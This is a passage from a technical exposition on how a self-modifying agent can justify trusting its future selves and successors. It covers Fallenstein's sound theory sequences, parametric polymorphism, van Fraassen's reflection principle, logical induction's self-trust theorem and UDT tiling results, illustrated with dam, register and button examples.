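The earlier consistency proof still works now that each theory in the stack adds only the consistency of the one below it. Since all the theories are consistent, their extra axioms are true, and so is everything they prove. They don't prove that ZFC is inconsistent, because the derivation of that claim fails at line 2. Assuming that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent doesn't rule out that it wrongly proves ZFC inconsistent.

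Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay had already found a sound sequence in answer to a question from Haim Gaifman, according to Łełyk and Walsh. Fallenstein showed how an agent could use such a sequence, since trusting a theory's consistency is enough to justify relying on some of its conclusions.

Suppose the dam agent's goal G is that the water stays below the top of the dam every day. If the river model is computable, a finite calculation can check this for any particular day. On day 0 the agent can reason in T0 as follows.

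1. Tomorrow's self takes an action b only if T1 proves "if b, then G".
2. Suppose that statement were false. Then tomorrow's self would take b, and the water would go over the top on some particular day.
3. T1 could calculate the river's level up to that day and prove that the statement is false. It would then have proved a contradiction.
4. But T1 is consistent. So the statement is true, and if tomorrow's self takes b, the water stays below the top.

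This works for any goal of the form "at every time, a checkable condition holds", provided a finite calculation can also check whether the agent takes b. Fallenstein's example is "do not destroy the world". An action that would destroy the world would do so at some definite time, so simulating the world up to that time would refute any proof that the action is safe.

The goal of pressing a button at some time doesn't have this form, because no finite calculation can show that the agent never presses it. T1 could therefore be consistent and still prove the false statement that the agent will press the button. So T1's proof isn't enough to prove in T0 that the agent will press it, and Fallenstein's sequence doesn't let the agent put off pressing.

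In the two-register example, the sequence lets Monday's self trust Tuesday's proof and leave the registers open, because whether two numbers have the right sum and product is checkable. The dam agent can also let the water cross its red line on Tuesday because it expects Thursday's self to bring the water back down. It no longer needs a separate level of a finite stack for each deferral.

The theories still differ from day to day, and the agent still can't fully trust a copy that uses today's theory. *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* describes Yudkowsky's original problem as how an AI can replace itself with a better one that "believes in as much mathematics". Fallenstein's agent comes close to this. Logicians often measure a theory's strength by an ordinal, and the ordinals of the agent's successive theories never increase. Ordinals can't decrease forever, so from some day on all the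 theories have the same strength by this measure. Fallenstein conjectured that they all have the same strength as PA but hadn't had time to check.

The agent also can't prove that its successors will always be able to defer. As far as it can tell, a contradiction in ZFC might turn up one day and leave the agent at that time with no trusted successor. Fallenstein's agent can't rule this out, while Herreshoff's agent believes it will happen. A designer who doubts ZFC can instead use a condition about contradictions in T0. The theories are then consistent as long as PA, PA plus the consistency of PA, and every theory reached by repeating this step finitely many times are consistent.

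### Which goals can a sequence support?

Fallenstein's sequence covers safety goals because each theory in it proves that the next is consistent. Other goals require each theory to prove something stronger about the next, such as 1-consistency or 2-consistency. A theory is 1-consistent if adding any true statement of the form "for every x, a check succeeds" leads to no contradiction. This is equivalent to Σ₁-soundness, which means that the theory proves no false statement of the form "there is an x for which a check succeeds". A theory is 2-consistent if adding any true statement of the form "for every x there is a y for which a check succeeds" leads to no contradiction.

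Łełyk and Walsh report that Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh found that there is a computable sequence of 1-consistent theories in which each theory proves that the next is 1-consistent, but that there is no such sequence for 2-consistency.

| Form of the goal | Example | Trust needed | Computable sequence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every time, a check succeeds | The water never goes over the top | Consistency | Yes |
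| At some time, a check succeeds | The agent presses the button | 1-consistency | Yes |
| After every time, a check succeeds again later | The reservoir fills again and again | 1-consistency | Yes |
| From some time on, a check always succeeds | The water drops below the red line for good | 2-consistency | No |

So reachability goals don't fit Fallenstein's sequence, but they do fit the 1-consistent sequence, and an agent using it eventually presses the button. Suppose that each day the agent searches for a proof that it will press later, and presses if it finds none within a time limit that PA can prove is always finite. T0 trusts T1 about existence claims, so by the usual argument T0 proves that the agent will press on some later day. This is an existence claim, and T0 proves no false ones, so the agent does press, on a day when the proof that it will press later takes too long to find.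 The argument puts no limit on the delay, which may be enormous.

A variant of Gödel's argument shows that there is no computable sequence of theories containing PA in which the first is 2-consistent and each proves that the next is 2-consistent. Let D be the statement that such a sequence exists.

1. Suppose D is true, and let the theories be T0, T1, T2 and so on.
2. From T1 onwards, each theory proves the next 2-consistent. This is a truth of the form "for every n there is a proof", so adding it to T0 leads to no contradiction.
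3. T0 also proves that T1 is 2-consistent. With the added truth, it therefore proves D, using the sequence that starts at T1.
4. So D is consistent with T0, and therefore with PA.

PA plus D can carry out this argument, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it must then be inconsistent, so D is false. Line 2 fails for 1-consistent theories, because a 1-consistent theory need only be consistent with truths of the simpler form "for every x, a check succeeds".

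Łełyk and Walsh show that 2-consistent sequences exist if their definitions are allowed to depend on questions that no program can settle. An agent that runs on a computer couldn't follow such a sequence.

### Discounted reward as a safety claim

With discounting, the agent's criterion of action can be rewritten in the same form as a safety goal. Let u(a, t) be the expected utility, from 0 to 1, that the agent receives t steps from now if it takes action a. Each step t has a weight γₜ, and the weights again have a finite total. To take a, the agent must prove that a's total weighted utility is at least that of the fallback f.

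Both totals are infinite sums, so no finite calculation compares them directly. Fallenstein and Soares replace the comparison with an equivalent statement about all possible cut-off points M and N:

γ₀u(a, 0) + … + γ_M u(a, M) + (γ_M₊₁ + γ_M₊₂ + …) ≥ γ₀u(f, 0) + … + γ_N u(f, N).

The left side is the action's utility up to step M, plus the most it could gain afterwards. The right side is the fallback's utility up to step N, counting later steps as zero. The infinite sum in the bracket equals the total weight minus the weights already used. So if the weights, their total and the utilities are computable fractions, a finite calculation can check the inequality for any given M and N.

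For example, let the weights be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Action a earns 0 on day 0 and 1 on every later day, for a weighted total of 0.5. The fallback earns 0.6 every day, so its weighted total is 0.6. If the agent's theory proved that a was at least as good, three days of calculation would refute that claim. With M = 0, the left side is 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, which is less than the right side with N = 2, 0.6 × 0.875 = 0.525.

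An agent reasoning in Tₙ can therefore trust tomorrow's proof in Tₙ₊₁ that an action is at least as good as the fallback. Fallenstein and Soares report that this yields a version of their self-modification result, but they omit the details for lack of space.

The argument depends on the words "at least as good". The claim that a is strictly better than f has the opposite form. It is an existence claim, true exactly when some finite calculation puts a ahead even if a earns nothing afterwards and f earns the maximum. Fallenstein's sequence gives no general reason to trust such claims, and the Gödel machine's original target theorem is a strict comparison. Requiring a fixed margin, such as "better by at least 0.01", restores the checkable form.

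### One theory with an unknown number

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other construction, which they call parametric polymorphism, lets the agent use the same theory every day. The designer adds a constant κ to a theory that is true of the whole numbers. It stands for some whole number, but no axiom fixes which one. (Weaver's proposal uses an endless list of such constants, but here there is only one.) The new theory, Tκ, trusts its own proofs in a weakened form:

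if κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ, then φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ.

If φ doesn't mention κ, this becomes "if κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ, then φ". If Tκ could prove that κ > 0, then by Löb's theorem it could prove every such φ, including false ones. It can't prove that κ > 0, because its axioms are also true when κ is 0. The new axioms are trivially true in that case, since they only apply when κ > 0.

By induction, the axioms are true for every other value of κ as well. Suppose they are true when κ is 6, and consider κ = 7. If Tκ proves φ, then φ is true whenever Tκ's axioms are, so φ is true when κ is 6. Since 6 is 7 − 1, φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ, as the new axiom requires. The same argument works for every other step from one number to the next.

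The dam agent can now use a criterion that mentions κ. On day d, it may take an action only if Tκ proves that the water stays below the top through day d + κ if the agent takes that action. Suppose it has already proved that today's gate setting is safe for today and that tomorrow's fallback would meet the criterion. On day 0, it can then approve letting its future self choose tomorrow's setting.

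1. If κ = 0, the agent needs safety only through day 0, which it has already proved.
2. If κ > 0, tomorrow's self will take an action b only if Tκ proves "if b, then the water stays below the top through day 1 + κ".
3. By the trust axiom, this holds with κ − 1 in place of κ. So if tomorrow's self takes b, the water stays below the top through day 1 + (κ − 1).
4. This is day κ, the day that today's criterion requires.

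Trusting tomorrow's proof lowers κ by one, but that proof also extends one day further into the future, so the two effects cancel out. Tomorrow's self can approve the next day's self using the same theory and criterion.

From outside Tκ, we can see that the agent keeps the water below the top of the dam forever, because its proofs are correct whatever number κ is. The agent can't draw this conclusion itself. If it hasn't worked out tomorrow's gate setting, it may not even be able to prove that the water will stay below the top tomorrow, only that it will if κ is at least 1.

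The agent can also trust an exact copy of itself, provided the copy acts one day later. If the copy acts on the same day, no day passes to offset the lost unit of κ, so the agent can establish safety only through day d + κ − 1.

Safety goals suit this construction because the agent can divide them by day, so that when κ is 0 it has to deal only with today. It can't divide the goal of pressing the button at some time in the same way. Even for the case where κ is 0, it would have to prove that it will press the button later before it could wait, and the trust axiom doesn't help in that case. So it presses the button now. Trusting its future self therefore doesn't make the agent postpone forever, but the agent also can't leave such a goal to its later reasoning.

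None of this gives κ a clear meaning for the agent. If the designer added "κ = 1,000,000" to the theory whose proofs the agent trusts, the trust axiom would give "if κ > 0, then κ − 1 = 1,000,000", which contradicts the added equation. Even adding "κ > 0" would make the theory inconsistent, by Löb's theorem. The agent therefore has to use κ in its planning without ever proving that κ > 0.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff present both the waterfall and κ as technical results, not as realistic accounts of what a rational agent should believe. The difficulty with the waterfall is the false belief about set theory. It is unclear what the number κ would represent to the agent, or what it would mean for the agent to believe the axioms about it. Fallenstein and Soares call the sound sequence a partial solution and leave a fully satisfying one as an open problem.

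## Trusting future beliefs that come in degrees

Every agent so far has needed a proof before it would rely on its later self. An agent that weighs probabilities can settle for less. In the register example, a right pair is worth 1, empty registers are worth 1/2 and a wrong pair is worth 0. Suppose Monday's self gives probability r to Tuesday's self writing a right pair and probability w to its writing a wrong one. Leaving the registers open is then worth

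r + (1 − r − w)/2 = 1/2 + (r − w)/2.

Sealing the registers is worth 1/2, so the agent should leave them open whenever r is greater than w. With r = 0.9 and w = 0.001, leaving them open is worth about 0.95.

Löb's theorem doesn't rule out such probabilities. If we read □φ as "φ has probability at least 0.99", fact (B) fails, because an agent can give 0.99 to both φ → ψ and φ but only 0.98 to ψ. But the agent still needs a reason to think that w is small, and some plans require w to be very small.

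In the endless sequence of agents, each agent can continue, quit or explode. Agent n earns 2⁻ⁿ by continuing, plus whatever the next agent's choice earns. Quitting earns 0 and exploding earns −10. Agents that rely on proofs could justify continuing only if they considered continuing before exploding. The next agent can consider quitting first, because an inconsistency in arithmetic would then only make it quit.

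An agent that uses probabilities doesn't depend on this order. Suppose it gives probability p to the next agent exploding, and otherwise expects everyone to continue. Agent 0 should continue if p is below about 0.18. Agent 10 has only about 0.002 left to gain, so it needs p below about 1 in 5,000, and agent 20 needs p below about 1 in 5 million. No fixed level of trust short of certainty is enough for the whole sequence.

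### Van Fraassen's principle

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for trusting one's later probabilities in "Belief and the Will" (1984), and van Fraassen (1995) defends and generalises it:

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) = r) = r.

The left side is today's probability for φ given that tomorrow's probability for φ will be r. Van Fraassen called this principle Reflection, but it is different from the reflection rule for inferring φ from □φ.

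Suppose the dam agent will read an upstream gauge tomorrow. It expects a high reading with probability 0.3, which would raise its probability of a flood to 0.8. Otherwise the reading will be low, which would lower that probability to 0.1. By the principle, today's probability must be 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs says roughly that an agent should treat its future selves as experts, so that its present probability equals the probability it expects, on average, to have later.

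One argument for the principle uses bets. Suppose the agent assigns a flood probability 0.5 today but is certain that it will assign it 0.31 tomorrow. A bookmaker can sell the agent a bet for 50 cents that pays $1 if there is a flood, then buy it back tomorrow for 31 cents. The agent loses 19 cents whether or not there is a flood.

The principle also follows for an agent that is certain it will update correctly on true evidence. Given any reading that would lead it to assign φ probability r, φ has probability r. So φ also has probability r given only that the agent will see one of those readings.

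But an agent's beliefs can also change for reasons other than new evidence. Suppose the agent proves on Monday that a gate rule is safe, but knows that a disk failure overnight will erase both the proof and the conclusion, and that on Tuesday it will assign a probability of 0.7 to the rule being safe. The principle would require the agent to lower its probability to 0.7 on Monday, even though it still has the proof.

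Sleeping Beauty is a disputed counterexample to the principle. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, wake her again on Tuesday after erasing her memory of Monday. On Sunday she gives heads a probability of 1/2. The philosopher Adam Elga argues that when she wakes on Monday she should give it 1/3. Since she can foresee this on Sunday, he takes the case to violate the principle. Monton (2002) replies that van Fraassen can defend the principle by building on his own treatment of forgetting.

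A later self may also be impaired. Van Fraassen observes that his critics' examples mostly resemble the story of Ulysses, who foresees that the sirens' song will disturb his judgement. Suppose Ulysses expects to become 99 per cent sure that steering towards the rocks is safe. That expectation gives him no reason to be 99 per cent sure now, and he does better to have his crew tie him to the mast.

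Sealing the registers is a precaution of the same kind. But Ulysses has evidence about what the song does to sailors, whereas the proof-based agent seals the registers only because it can't prove that its Tuesday self will reason well. An agent that assigns probabilities to its beliefs can treat the two cases differently.

Philosophers disagree about how to handle the counterexamples. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, applies van Fraassen's principle to learning and other favourable changes, and adds a backward-looking principle for forgetting and other unfavourable ones. *Reflections on reflection* argues that van Fraassen's principle is less counterintuitive than it appears once we interpret it properly. Van Fraassen thinks that someone who states a probability makes a commitment and does not merely describe a state of mind. In practice, the dam agent should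 defer to a later self that has learned more, but not to one that has lost data or suffered a fault, so it has to judge which kind its later self will be.

### Knowing one's own probabilities, but not exactly

Van Fraassen's principle uses sentences about the agent's own probabilities. An agent that can form such sentences in a theory like T can also form a liar sentence L that is equivalent to "my probability for L is less than 0.5". Suppose that the agent always knows its own probabilities exactly.

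1. If its probability for L is less than 0.5, it is certain of this and therefore certain of L. Its probability for L is then 1.
2. If its probability for L is 0.5 or more, it is certain of this and therefore certain that L is false. Its probability for L is then 0.

Both cases lead to a contradiction. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász found a way around it in 2013. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents their result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem, which implies that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth. Their system assigns a probability to every sentence, including sentences about its own probabilities, and meets this condition:

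if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The system can therefore be certain that its probability for φ lies between 0.69999 and 0.70001, or within any narrower range around 0.7, but it can't be certain that the probability is exactly 0.7.

This is enough to make L harmless. If P(L) were below 0.5, the system would assign that fact probability 1, and P(L) would be 1. If P(L) were above 0.5, the system would assign that fact probability 1, and P(L) would be 0. Therefore P(L) is exactly 0.5. The system assigns probability 1 to P(L) being extremely close to 0.5, but only probability 0.5 to its being below 0.5.

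*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* says that Christiano brought the idea to a week-long MIRI workshop. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that a suitable assignment of probabilities exists but doesn't show how to compute it, and no machine could run the system as it stands.

### Postponement with probabilities

Fallenstein's short report "Procrastination in probabilistic logic" (2014), mentioned in MIRI's *New paper* (2014), returns to the problem of the agent that postpones pressing its button forever. According to the forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, Christiano's logic fails on this problem.

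The post gives a simple argument for a related construction that uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the probable output of any program, including programs that consult the oracle. Suppose a different agent faces the button each day and presses it unless the oracle gives probability 1 that a later agent will. Let qₙ be the oracle's probability that some agent presses the button on day n or later.

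1. Suppose qₙ is less than 1 for some day n.
2. Then qₙ₊₁ is also less than 1, because pressing on day n + 1 or later counts as pressing on day n or later.
3. So the agent on day n is not certain that a later agent will press, and it presses the button itself.
4. Then qₙ is 1, which contradicts line 1.

So qₙ is 1 for every n. But this doesn't determine what any particular agent does. The oracle can consistently report that each agent waits and also that the button will certainly be pressed. The agents may then wait forever, each certain that a later one will act.

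According to the post, its proof is not exactly analogous to the one for Christiano's logic. Still, ordinary coherence among probabilities allows the same combination of beliefs. A coherent assignment can give probability 0 to pressing on each particular day but probability 1 to pressing on some day. The theories in Marcello's waterfall had the same fault.

### Learning to trust unfinished calculations

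Tuesday's self finds the right pair by calculating, without observing anything new. Standard probability theory can't describe an agent that is uncertain about a calculation. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, give the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, so the laws of probability require the agent to be at least as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

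Their alternative, which they first set out in *Logical Induction* (2016), treats probabilities as prices in a market. It has four parts.

- A theorem prover publishes a longer finite list of theorems of T each day.
- The reasoner sets a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for each sentence φ on day n. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true.
- A trader is a program that decides each day which shares to buy and sell at the reasoner's prices. Its running time on day n may grow only as a polynomial in n.
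- A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited, judging by what the published theorems have not yet ruled out.

A logical inductor is a reasoner that no such trader exploits. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can be one.

This requirement forces the prices to follow patterns. Suppose a fast program lists theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, and the reasoner prices each new one at 0.6. A trader could buy a share in every theorem for 60 cents and collect $1 when the prover published it. Since no trader can do this forever, the inductor's price for φₙ on day n approaches 1, even if the prover needs far longer than n days to reach φₙ. For a claim such as "the nth digit of π is a 7", where no fast program can do better than guessing, the price should approach 0.1.

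An inductor also comes to trust T in a limited way. If T is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's probability on day n that there is a proof of a contradiction in T with at most f(n) symbols tends to 0. Monday's self needs only bounded consistency to rule out wrong pairs, so an experienced inductor could give w a very small value.

It never becomes certain that T is consistent without any bound, because its probability for any sentence that T can't prove settles below 1.

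### The self-trust theorem

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that an inductor trusts its future prices, which depend on much more than proofs. They define a deferral function f, which sends each day n to a later day f(n) and which the inductor can compute in time polynomial in f(n). For any sequence of sentences that a fast program can list,

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ(P_f(n)(φₙ)),

where Eₙ is the inductor's expectation on day n, and the difference between the two sides tends to 0. So in the long run, the inductor doesn't expect its probability to move in any particular direction.

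This resembles the averaged form of van Fraassen's principle, but it doesn't amount to trust. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a reasoner that gives φ probability 0.5 today and is sure that its later self will work out whether φ is true, then give it probability 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false. The average probability it expects its later self to give φ is still 0.5, but it clearly shouldn't defer to that later self.

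A better condition requires today's probability for φ, conditional on the later probability for φ exceeding p, to be at least p. Replacing high probability with provability would turn this into the soundness schema. But a liar sentence refutes the condition. Let χ be equivalent to "my later probability for χ is less than p". If the later probability exceeds p, χ is false, so today's conditional probability for χ should be 0, but the condition requires it to be at least p.

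The theorem avoids this by blurring the supposition. In place of a sharp test of whether the later probability exceeds p, it uses a weight α that is 0 up to p, rises steadily from there, and reaches 1 at p + δ, where δ is a small positive number. If p is 0.9 and δ is 0.05, a later probability of 0.92 gets weight 0.4, and anything above 0.95 gets weight 1. The theorem then states

Eₙ(1(φₙ) × α) ≳ p × Eₙ(α).

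Here 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise, and ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right tends to 0 as n grows. If the inductor's expectation for α is 0.5, its expectation for the product of 1(φₙ) and α must be at least about 0.45. It therefore gives φₙ a probability of at least about 0.9 when it supposes that its later self will be this confident.

The proof in *Logical Induction* has three main steps.

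1. On day f(n), the inductor knows its own price for φₙ closely enough to work out α. Its expectation for 1(φₙ) × α is therefore about P_f(n)(φₙ) × α.
2. The weight α is above 0 only when P_f(n)(φₙ) is above p. So this expectation is at least about p × α.
3. If the inductor's expectation on day n failed to respect this inequality again and again, a trader could profit by buying on day n and selling on day f(n). So the inequality also holds on day n, with an error that tends to 0.

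The liar sentences no longer cause trouble, because an inductor's probability for them converges to p. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a brain scanner who asks how likely you think the claim "You will give this claim a probability below 80 per cent at ten tomorrow morning" is. Becoming confident that it is true, or that it is false, gives you reason to change your mind, so your probability ends up so close to 80 per cent that you can't tell which side the scanner will report. The blurred weight is then close to 0, so the liar sentence hardly counts.

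### From beliefs to decisions

The theorem describes what happens as n grows, and permits any behaviour over a finite number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the known bounds on how quickly the errors shrink are poor. Monday's self has to decide about the seal on a particular day, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that its trust in Tuesday's self is sensible by then.

Small errors can also accumulate. An agent that defers to its next self every day might make an error of 1/n on day n, and the sum of these errors grows without limit even though they tend to 0. The theorem is also uninformative when the inductor thinks its later self is unlikely to be confident, since both sides of the inequality are then close to 0.

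It also doesn't settle whether the agent should leave the registers open. To decide, the agent must compare what would happen under each option, including the one it will reject. If its program will in fact seal the registers, then "the agent leaves them open" is false as a matter of calculation, but the agent still needs sensible beliefs about what would follow if it were true. Garrabrant and colleagues say it is unclear whether inductors have good beliefs about such impossible suppositions, and point out that their algorithm doesn't make decisions.

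The agent could also still postpone. If it never presses its button but T can't prove this, an inductor's probability that the agent will press some day never falls to 0, and the theorem doesn't limit how high that probability can stay.

### Earlier moments trusting later ones

Demski and colleagues define trust in terms of decisions. They divide an agent into agent-moments, each of which makes a single choice. An earlier moment trusts a later one if, given the opportunity, it wouldn't prefer to change what the later one does. It therefore doesn't have to prove that the later choice will be good. An agent tiles if its earlier moments trust its later ones.

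Agents that maximise expected utility can fail even this test. In a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. An agent that has seen heads and updated on it has nothing to gain by paying, so it refuses. Before the toss, the agent would therefore want to rewrite its later self to pay.

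Demski and colleagues use updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent always evaluates its choices from its starting point, before any observation, so it pays the $10. Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, chooses a response to each observation o separately:

π*(o) = the action a with the highest E(u | π*(o) = a).

Here π* is the agent's policy, which maps observations (including memories) to actions. E(u) is expected utility under the agent's starting probabilities.

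A later version, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues briefly prove that it tiles if a policy's value depends only on its outward behaviour. For any policy that modifies itself, another behaves the same way without self-modification and is worth just as much. But UDT 1.1 settles every choice in advance with a single calculation, so the agent never has to trust its later reasoning. The Vingean principle rules out such foresight.

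An agent using UDT 1.0 reasons separately at each moment, so its choices may fail to coordinate. In one example, an agent chooses between a green and a red button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If the agent, when making one choice, assigns probability q to choosing green the other time, then the expected payoff is 10q for green and 5(1 − q) for red. It therefore chooses red whenever q is below 1/3, even though choosing green both times would pay more. Such an agent could gain by forcing itself to choose green the other time.

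The main theorem, that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action, therefore needs five assumptions.

- Limited Self-Modification: a self-modifying action fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and that response is not itself self-modifying.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: a self-modifying action is worth the same as one that looks identical from outside but changes nothing, given that the agent would respond in the fixed way anyway.
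- Faith in Joint Argmax: if the later moment takes whichever response belongs to the best pair of present and later responses, the agent expects at least the value of that pair.
- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the response its later moment judges best is also the one that belongs to the best pair.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it always chooses by the UDT 1.0 rule, though it need not know which action the rule will select.

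Suppose the dam agent could hard-wire itself to open two gates if tomorrow's reading indicates a flood, and that doing so is worth 0.8. Suppose also that the best combination of a gate setting today and a response tomorrow is worth 0.9. The proof is as follows.

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, hard-wiring is worth the same as a look-alike action today after which the later moment opens two gates of its own accord. Both are worth 0.8.
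2. The best pair is worth at least as much as this one, and here it is worth 0.9.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent expects at least 0.9 if it chooses well today and its later moment takes the response from the best pair, whichever that is.
4. By Action Coordination, the response that the later moment judges best is that response.
5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent is already certain that its later moment will choose this way. It therefore expects at least 0.9 without any modification, and has no reason to hard-wire the response.

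With Faith in Joint Argmax as an assumption, the agent never has to infer φ from a proof of φ that it hasn't seen. Demski and colleagues consider this assumption rather strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The agent doesn't have to predict its later action, but it has to estimate that action's value as well as if it had predicted the action. They call this almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

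The proof also uses expectations about the agent's own expectations, which can lead to liar sentences. Christiano's probabilistic logic could handle these, but no machine can compute it. Logical induction is computable but fits UDT badly, because a UDT agent acts on its starting probabilities and a logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches and only conjecture how to combine the two.

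The theorem's conclusion is also modest, because an agent with foolish starting beliefs could meet all five assumptions and be content with later choices that were bad.

### Errors in predicting one's own choice

A follow-up note, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, cites *Understanding Trust* by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport and tries to weaken the assumption about chess moves. It replaces Faith in Joint Argmax with a version in which the agent may expect its later choice to fall short of the best pair's value by up to ε.

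Suppose the dam agent expects only 0.87 from leaving tomorrow's choice open, although the best pair is worth 0.9, so ε is 0.03. Hard-wiring the best response would bring 0.9, so the agent may prefer it, but by no more than 0.03. The error does not grow in the proof because the proof uses Faith in Joint Argmax only once and no other step multiplies the error. The bound has to hold for every relevant pair of observations, so ε is the largest error across those pairs.

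The agent may also be slightly unsure of the other assumptions, that its moments coordinate and that it will follow its own decision rule. The note shows that these errors add to the first. With errors of 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01, the agent does not prefer any modification by more than 0.05.

To shrink the errors, the note turns to an agent that makes the same kind of decision round after round and learns from the rewards. It uses a 2023 model by Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer, in which competing hypotheses recommend actions and predict rewards, and the agent must eventually take seriously those whose recommendations earn the rewards they predict. Under the note's conditions, the agent's average error tends to 0, but individual errors can continue forever. For example, if the agent makes an error of 0.03 on rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and none on the other rounds, its average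 error still tends to 0.

Even if the agent learns the values, its choices at different moments may not be coordinated. One of the note's solutions assumes that the agent's response to one observation is independent of its response to another, which is hard to accept when a single program produces both. Another solution has the agent try every combination of present and later responses infinitely often, but less and less frequently. The dam agent would then sometimes have to keep the gates shut during a flood.

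The note concedes that an agent that decides only once can't use this second route. The agent decides only once whether to give up the emergency spillway, so it has no earlier rounds in which to learn how far its Friday self might fall short.
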